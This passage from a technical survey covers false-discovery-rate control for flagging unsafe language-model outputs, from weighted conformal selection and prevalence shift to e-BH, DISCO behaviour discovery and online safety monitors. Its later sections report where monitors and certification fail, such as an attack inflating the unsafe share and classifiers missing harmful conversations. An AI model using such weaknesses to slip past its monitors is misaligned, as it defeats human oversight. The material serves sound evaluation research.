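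| Topic | Share of calibration outputs | Share of safe outputs under test | Weight | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.0006 |
| Medicine | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.0050 |

If only medical outputs were unsafe, BH would need to flag at least 498 of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1, compared with 100 for unweighted p-values. The effective sample size, a common summary of this loss, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 360 here. *Beyond Validity* warns against using it in place of n in conformal guarantees, because two calibration sets with the same effective sample size can have their largest weights at different score levels.

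Weights can't compensate for prompts that are missing from the calibration set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the method needs overlap between the old and new distributions and doesn't correct for arbitrary changes. For example, if the judge becomes harsher on medical answers, the p-values are wrong even with perfect topic weights.

### Why weights can break PRDS

With equal weights, a larger p-value for one safe output means higher calibration scores, which can only raise the other p-values. Jin and Candès show that weights can break this pattern. Suppose output i and two calibration outputs have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with weights of 1, 5 and 1. Another new output scores 0.5 and has a weight of 1:

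| Score of output i | p-value of output i | Weight of calibration outputs above 0.5 | Total calibration weight | p-value of the other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/7 | 5 | 6 | 6/7 |
| 0.7 | 6/7 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Output i's p-value rises from the first row to the second, and the other p-value falls, because the heavy output with a score of 0.7 is no longer in the calibration set.

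Jin and Candès proved that BH still controls the FDR in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded, and the FDR stayed within the target in all their experiments. They left open whether BH controls the FDR in every finite sample, and Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, found that it doesn't. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration cases, eight tests and a largest weight 137 times the smallest, the FDR is 11.4% against a target of 10%. In numerical searches, Lim never found an FDR above 1.52 times the target.

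Lim also proves an upper bound on the excess. The bound is small when Bm/(nα) is small, where B is the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight, but it is too loose for most evaluations. With B = 9, as in the topic example, and only 100 tests, guaranteeing an FDR below 13% at α = 0.1 requires about 340,000 calibration outputs. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction also applies, since each weighted p-value is valid on its own.

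### Weighted conformalized selection

Jin and Candès's own procedure, weighted conformalized selection, controls the FDR exactly if the weights are correct and the outputs are independent. It gives each output its own cutoff:

1. For output j, recompute every other output's p-value as the share of total weight that scores at least as high, counting output j among the calibration outputs.
2. Replace output j's own p-value with 0, run BH on the list and let Rⱼ be the number of flags.
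3. Keep output j if its original weighted p-value is at most αRⱼ/m.
4. After doing this for every output, find the largest r for which at least r of the kept outputs have Rⱼ ≤ r, and flag those outputs.

The recomputed p-values in step 1 treat output j and the calibration outputs alike. If output j is safe, Rⱼ therefore depends on the pool of these outputs but not on which of them is output j. Given the pool, output j passes step 3 with probability at most αRⱼ/m. If output j is on the final list after step 4, the list contains at least Rⱼ outputs, so wrongly flagging output j adds at most 1/Rⱼ to the FDP. Its expected contribution is at most α/m, as in the proofs for BH.

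Step 4 can discard too many outputs. In a simulation with 250 calibration cases and 100 tests, this version selected nothing. Jin and Candès recommend multiplying each Rⱼ in step 4 by a random number between 0 and 1, either a separate one for each output or a single one for all. This keeps the guarantee and never flags fewer outputs than omitting the random number. On a bank marketing data set with about 3,700 test cases, the procedure and plain BH disagreed on at most five cases.

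The independence assumption rules out outputs that share templates. Lee and Ren have a weighted version of the subsampling e-values for such outputs. The weights correct for a change in the mix of templates, and this version also assumes that the evaluator knows them. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) proves FDR control under covariate shift for another procedure based on weighted p-values.

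### Estimated weights

Evaluators usually have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish new prompts from calibration prompts and convert its predicted probabilities into likelihood ratios. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) estimated weights with logistic regression in a simulation where that model was correct and found that unweighted methods failed to control the FDR under the shift.

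Jin and Candès bound how much errors in the estimated weights can raise the FDR, provided that the evaluator estimates the weights on separate data. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the FDR of their procedure is at most about γ²α, where α is the target. For γ = 1.5 and a target of 10%, the bound is about 22.5%. It depends on the worst error over all possible prompts, which nobody can check when prompts are free text.

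Very detailed features also produce extreme weights. With a classifier as accurate as the one Fomin used to identify a prompt's data set, most calibration prompts would get weights near zero and a few would have most of the total weight. Coarse features such as topic and language give more stable weights, but they correct only for changes in those features.

### Changed base rates

The share of unsafe outputs can also differ between the calibration set and the new batch. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, shows that this can invalidate conformal selection when the denominator of its p-values counts all calibration outputs, both safe and unsafe. Suppose an evaluator certifies outputs for release using a calibration set that is 20% unsafe, but an attack makes 80% of the new batch unsafe. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the unsafe share of released outputs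 can approach 40%.

Ranking new outputs only against unsafe calibration outputs restores the guarantee if the unsafe outputs in both sets have the same score distribution. In one of Choi's simulations with these proportions, the FDR fell from 30.4% to 4.0% and power from 95% to 63%. An evaluator who flags outputs as unsafe by ranking them against safe calibration outputs already keeps the guarantee when only the base rate changes.

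A change in the scores of safe outputs is more dangerous. Let ε be the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the probability that a new safe output's score falls in the set and the probability that a calibration output's score does. Choi proves that the FDR of BH is at most π₀α(1 + (n + 1)ε). With n = 999 calibration outputs, this bound is 1.1π₀α when ε = 0.0001 and 11π₀α when ε = 0.01.

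The FDR can become that high. One of Choi's examples has 2,000 tests, with 80% of the nulls true and α set to 0.1. If 1.5% of the true nulls score higher than all 999 calibration cases and every false null has a very low score, the FDR is at least 82%. Harmless answers in a language missing from the calibration set could raise the FDR in this way. Collecting more calibration outputs of the old kind makes the problem worse, because BH can then flag smaller groups.

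### Labelling a sample of the new batch

Choi's remedy is a pilot sample, a random sample of the new population that people label before the screening. The evaluator then has to decide whether to combine it with the old calibration data. Choi compared the options on a task of selecting soluble molecules, with a target FDR of 10%. The old data were either representative of insoluble molecules or biased towards those with a certain chemical property:

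| Calibration data | FDR, old data representative | FDR, old data biased | Power, old data representative | Power, old data biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 4.0% | 20.6% | 8% | 40% |
| Old data and 100 new labels | 7.8% | 17.7% | 16% | 35% |
| 100 new labels only | 3.4% | 3.4% | 7% | 7% |
| 500 new labels only | 7.7% | 7.3% | 15% | 14% |

Adding the old data to a small pilot doubled its power when the old data were representative, but led to too many false discoveries when they weren't. With 500 new labels, the old data added little. Choi also derives a stricter BH level that controls the false discovery rate whatever the old data look like, but using the combined data at that level never selects anything that the pilot alone would have missed.

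For a mostly safe model, a pilot of 500 outputs might contain 495 safe ones. If 10,000 new outputs are ranked against those 495, BH at α = 0.1 must flag at least 202 if it flags any. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, Choi's results imply that even a perfect judge needs at least 900 safe calibration outputs for its power to approach 100% in a large batch.

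## Testing patterns of behaviour during an adaptive search

A list of flagged outputs shows that a model sometimes fails, but to fix the failures, a developer needs to know what they have in common. An evaluator may therefore want to report a pattern, such as "when users ask about drug doses, the model gives unsafe advice more than 20% of the time". The null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 20%. To test it, the evaluator draws new prompts of that kind and counts the unsafe answers. A false discovery is then a reported pattern for which the null hypothesis is true.

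In the Google DeepMind study *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the search for such patterns behaviour discovery. During the search, a language model usually proposes the claims to test, so the evaluator has no fixed list. Earlier results affect what the model proposes or tests next. The claims also overlap. For example, a question about children's drug doses is relevant to both a claim about doses and a claim about children. This dependence is hard to describe, which is a reason to use e-BH.

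### Multiplying e-values as the answers come in

For the claim about drug doses, the evaluator can start with an e-value of 1, double it after each unsafe answer and multiply it by 0.75 after each safe one. If the true rate of unsafe answers is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. After 30 answers, 12 of them unsafe, the e-value is 2¹² × 0.75¹⁸, or about 23. With 6 unsafe answers, it would be about 0.06.

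In an adaptive search, each e-value comes from a new prompt and a new answer. If the null is true, the next answer is unsafe with probability at most 20% whatever the earlier answers were, so each e-value has a mean of at most 1 given the past, and the e-values can be multiplied. Multiplying the e-values of several judges fails because the judges repeat each other's errors on the same text.

The running product is an e-process, a nonnegative sequence whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, even if the decision to stop depends on everything seen so far.

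The new prompts have to be drawn independently from the kind of prompt that the claim describes. If all 30 prompts reword one question and get the same result, the e-value is 2³⁰, about a billion, with probability 20%. A prompt writer who has seen which earlier prompts produced unsafe answers can also bias the test by writing similar prompts.

### What early stopping does and does not disturb

Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly and stopping once it is small produces too many false positives. The practice is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. An evaluator using an e-process can check after every answer without this problem because, by Ville's inequality, an e-process has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α if the null is true. *Adaptive auditing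 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values in this way to test for model failures during an adaptive search.

Early stopping distorts the observed rate. An evaluator who stops when the e-value reaches 20 will stop if the first five answers are all unsafe. The observed rate is then 100%, even if the true rate is 40%, so estimating the true rate requires a new sample.

When there are several claims, the decision to stop testing one may depend on the results for the others. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) note in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* that e-BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α even if each claim has its own stopping rule, provided every e-process remains valid given the data for all the claims.

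*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example where that condition fails. An evaluator multiplies an e-value for a fair coin by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails, and the data for a second hypothesis reveal the coin's next toss. The evaluator tosses once, then tosses again only if those data show that the next toss will be heads. The four equally likely outcomes give e-values of 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

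Wang and colleagues prove that the problem can't arise when e-values are multiplied step by step, provided each new answer, given its prompt, is independent of everything before it. A fixed model that answers every prompt in a fresh conversation meets this condition. One answer can then update the evidence for several overlapping claims at once. But an evaluator who sees an answer while testing one claim, and only then decides whether to count it towards another, is choosing a bet after seeing the outcome, like the gambler who knows the next toss.

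An evaluator can also lose discoveries by collecting more data. With two claims and α = 0.1, e-BH flags both if both e-values are at least 10, and flags one alone if its e-value is at least 20. Suppose the first e-value is 15 and the second is 5. The evaluator tests both claims further, and the first e-value falls to 8 while the second rises to 15. Now e-BH flags nothing, although it would have flagged both if the evaluator had stopped testing the first claim at 15.

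Running e-BH on the highest value that each e-process has reached can break the FDR guarantee. Ville's inequality allows the use of this maximum for a single claim, but Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated two dependent true nulls for which it raised the FDR of e-BH to about 1.08α. The evaluator can restore the guarantee by first shrinking each maximum M with a function called an adjuster, such as √M − 1. To flag 10 of 30 claims at α = 0.1, e-BH needs e-values of at least 30 for those 10 claims, so with this adjuster each of their e-processes would have to reach 961 at some point. In a simulation with 200 hypotheses, adjusters reduced power considerably, while the FDR stayed within the target even without them.

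### Automated discovery without testing

Madras and colleagues measured how often language models report patterns that don't exist. In each of five tasks, an agent could send a fixed number of queries to a target model and then had to report patterns in its behaviour:

| Task | Pattern to look for | Typical null rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose English recipe is shorter than the French one | 10% | 900 |
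| Hedging | Contested topics on which the model answers without words of doubt | 33% | 600 |
| Cats | Prompts that often produce orange cats | 20% | 400 |
| Handedness | Activities that the model rarely shows people doing left-handed | 10% | 400 |
| Symmetry | Patterns that the model mirrors unusually well or badly | 90% | 400 |

The agents included Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used five methods from earlier work. In self-report, the agent asks the target model about its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads the queries over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing takes several samples per query from fewer categories. In adaptive red teaming, the agent writes new test prompts in response to earlier answers. The fifth method, the investigator agent, also keeps a research log.

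Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the researchers estimated the FDR by replication. They tested each reported claim on 100 new queries and used Storey's method, with λ = 0.5, to estimate the share of false claims from the new p-values. A claim counted as a true discovery if its new p-value was at most 0.05.

Across all tasks, the five methods had FDRs of roughly 40% to 100%. In one case, self-report produced the claim that an image model often fails to mirror dense patterns, but the model then mirrored 99 of 100 correctly. The FDR also depended on the agent. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 83% with Gemini and 8% with Claude, while the investigator agent did better with Gemini.

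The researchers then added e-BH. They spent half the queries on the original method and the other half on testing the claims it proposed, converted the p-values to e-values with a calibrator, and ran e-BH with a target of 10%. The arrows show the change:

| Method | FDR, text tasks | FDR, image tasks | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% → 1% | 67% → 19% | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
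| Uniform probing | 70% → 2% | 67% → 7% | 1.3 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% → 2% | 59% → 10% | 2.2 → 1.5 | 2.6 → 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% → 0% | 51% → 10% | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.7 → 2.7 |
| Investigator agent | 27% → 2% | 53% → 10% | 4.0 → 3.0 | 3.5 → 2.4 |

Overall, e-BH brought the FDR to around the target but also removed 36% of the true discoveries on average. On the handedness task, however, four of the five methods still had estimated FDRs of 17% to 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the claims were hard to test because these methods' prompts did less to enforce precise wording. The replication of a vague claim may test a different hypothesis from the original one, and error-rate guarantees don't cover that mismatch.

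### Why the number of claims matters

The e-BH procedure compares the kth largest e-value with K/(αk), where K is the number of claims. In an adaptive search, K isn't known in advance. One solution is to set K to the largest number of claims the agent could test, which is 30 if it has 900 queries and uses them in batches of 30. If it tests only 15 claims, every threshold is twice as high as it would be with K = 15.

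Setting K in e-BH to the number of claims tested when the search ends is invalid. Suppose all the nulls are true and α = 0.1. The kth claim's e-value is 10k with probability 1/(10k) and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator ends the search at the first nonzero e-value or after 30 claims. If the search ends with a nonzero e-value at claim k, the e-BH threshold for a single flag is 10k, so e-BH flags that claim. It therefore makes a false discovery in 33.5% of runs, even though every e-value is valid.

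The e-BH proof bounds the FDP by α/K times the sum of the null e-values. When K is fixed, the evaluator can take the mean of each e-value separately. In the example, K is random and tends to be small when a null e-value is large relative to K.

### How DISCO uses the actual number

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, restricts what the search can learn from the results. It repeats these steps until the queries run out:

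1. A selector, which is a language model, proposes a new claim or picks an earlier one to test further.
2. The first time a claim comes up, the agent fixes its statistical test. A separate model call that has seen no results writes a batch of prompts.
3. The target model answers them, the test gives a p-value, and DISCO multiplies the claim's e-value by κp^(κ−1).
4. DISCO freezes the claim if its e-value has reached a cutoff e_max or if it has had n_max batches. A frozen claim gets no more tests.
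5. The selector sees only which range, or bin, the e-value falls in. It never sees the exact e-value or the target's answers.

At the end, DISCO runs e-BH with K equal to the number of claims tested.

The theorem for the simplest version, with one bin below the cutoff and one above, is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H

Here K_max is the largest possible number of claims, and P_H is the probability that a true null reaches the cutoff within n_max batches. E_A is the mean e-value of a true null that has stayed below the cutoff, taken at the number of batches where this mean is largest. Besides the freezing and binning rules, the theorem assumes that each answer depends on the past only through its prompt, and that the p-values of true nulls have a known distribution. One can then estimate E_A and P_H by simulation.

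The proof works because the rest of the search can respond to a null's e-value only through its bin. Once the bins are known, the exact e-value gives no further information about K, so its mean can be taken separately. A run in which any true null reaches the cutoff is counted as entirely wrong, which adds at most K_max × P_H.

With α = 0.05, K_max = 30, κ = 0.2, a cutoff of 200 and at most ten batches, E_A is 0.82 and P_H is 0.00097. The bound, α × E_A + K_max × P_H, is therefore 0.041 + 0.029 = 0.07. A refinement that accounts for the total number of queries lowers it to 0.047. With a cutoff of 50 and at most three batches, the unrefined bound is 0.12. To guarantee a bound of α, the evaluator runs e-BH at level (α − K_max × P_H)/E_A.

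The known-distribution assumption holds exactly if, for example, the true rate of unsafe advice is 20% and the evaluator randomises the p-values to smooth out the steps in their distribution. If the rate is lower, the p-values tend to be larger, so a null is less likely to reach the cutoff. Madras and colleagues show that E_A is still at most 1 then.

In their main experiments, they computed a guarantee after each search from the number of claims and batches it had used. With probability at least 1 − δ, no true null reaches the cutoff, and if none does, the FDR is at most 10%. The average δ was 4.1% in the text tasks and 2.3% in the image tasks. If every discovery is treated as false in runs where a true null reaches the cutoff, the overall FDR bound is about 14% for text and 12% for images.

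### What the DISCO experiments found

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than e-BH with K fixed at its maximum:

| Method | FDR, text | FDR, image | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH with the maximum K | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Flag any claim whose e-value reaches 10 | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 5.9 |

It also found more than any of the five earlier methods with e-BH, although those methods could propose only a limited number of claims per run.

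Hiding the answers from the selector did not visibly reduce the number of true discoveries. Madras and colleagues also ran a variant in which the selector sees everything and the guarantee is based on the exact e-values below the cutoff. This variant averaged 5.3 true discoveries in the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version with bins. In the image tasks, the two averages were almost equal.

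The rule in the last row controls only the false positive rate for each claim, yet its estimated FDR was just as low, probably because most claims with strong evidence in these tasks were true. In a synthetic search where true patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded the FDR target while DISCO stayed within it. A search for rare harmful behaviour may be closer to the synthetic case.

None of the five tasks concerned a safety failure such as helping with an attack. The FDR estimates rely on a replication that used the same agent and target model as the search, so an agent that misjudges some kind of answer could confirm its own mistake. Counting every claim with a replication p-value above 0.05 as false gives DISCO an FDR of 3% for text and 2% for images. This stricter count can treat true patterns as false if they are too weak to show up in 100 queries. A pattern may also depend on how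 the agent wrote the prompts, and Madras and colleagues left that question for later work.

### Outputs that arrive continuously

e-BH requires the total number of outputs, which an evaluator doesn't have when a deployed model keeps producing them. Rerunning e-BH on all the outputs so far can withdraw earlier flags. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, solve both problems by giving the ith output a weight γᵢ in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. At any time, online e-BH finds the largest k for which at least k of the outputs so far have e-values of at least 1/(kαγᵢ), and flags those outputs. As more outputs arrive, k can grow but never shrink, so flags are permanent and an output that missed its threshold at first can be flagged later.

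Under any dependence, online e-BH keeps the expected maximum FDP over the whole search at or below α, because the FDP never exceeds α times the weighted sum of the null e-values. The evaluator can therefore use the results to decide when to stop, for example at the hundredth flag. For online BH, the p-value counterpart, FDR control at α under PRDS has been proved only at times fixed in advance. When the null p-values are positively dependent among themselves, its bound on the expected maximum FDP is α(1 + log(1/α)), or 33% for α = 0.1.

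An older method, e-LOND, decides on each output once and never revises the decision. Suppose there will be ten outputs with equal weights, α is 0.1, and the first two e-values are 60 and 120. At first, e-LOND and online e-BH both leave the first output unflagged, because a single flag requires an e-value of at least 100, and both flag the second. Online e-BH then flags the first output as well, because two flags require e-values of only 50 each. The later flag is useful for an audit, but it can't block an answer that a user has already read.

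In an endless stream, the weights have to shrink. With γᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)), which add up to 1, the 1,000th output needs an e-value of about 10 million to be the only flag at α = 0.1. Conformal e-values from 999 calibration outputs are at most 1,000, so online e-BH with these weights can never flag anything after the 99th output. An evaluator who can set a maximum number of outputs does better with equal weights, which turn the method back into ordinary e-BH. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) adapts the ideas behind closed e-BH in search of more powerful online procedures.

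### One calibrated threshold for a conversation

Some monitors check an output while the model is still producing it, so they can interrupt a harmful answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two such monitors. Both use a verifier model that, after each step, estimates the probability that the output is safe. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. The other, called e-valuator, learns how the estimates are distributed at each step and combines them into an e-process.

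To limit false alarms to a share ε of safe sequences, the simple monitor uses the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of safe calibration sequences that would trigger an alarm) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The monitor raises an alarm whenever the lowest estimate in a sequence is below the threshold, so the rule is equivalent to a test using a conformal p-value based on that lowest estimate. The test is valid even though the monitor checks at every step, because the calibration sequences go through the same checks. A stricter version keeps the false alarm rate within ε for most calibration sets rather than on average.

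The experiments covered solutions to mathematics problems, harmful single answers and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The simple monitor kept false alarms within the limit throughout, but one version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by the small model Mistral-7B. Neither approach always caught more bad sequences, but the simple monitor caught them earlier, after about half of the solution in the mathematics task.

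The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful single answers with a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. At a false alarm limit of 30%, replacing the mathematics verifier with Mistral's confidence in its own words reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%.

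These monitors control the false alarm rate for safe sequences, not the FDR, so most alarms can still be false when few conversations are harmful. The evaluator could wait until the conversations end, compute a p-value for each from its lowest estimate and run BH on the whole batch. That would control the FDR under the usual conditions, but the evaluator could no longer interrupt a harmful conversation.
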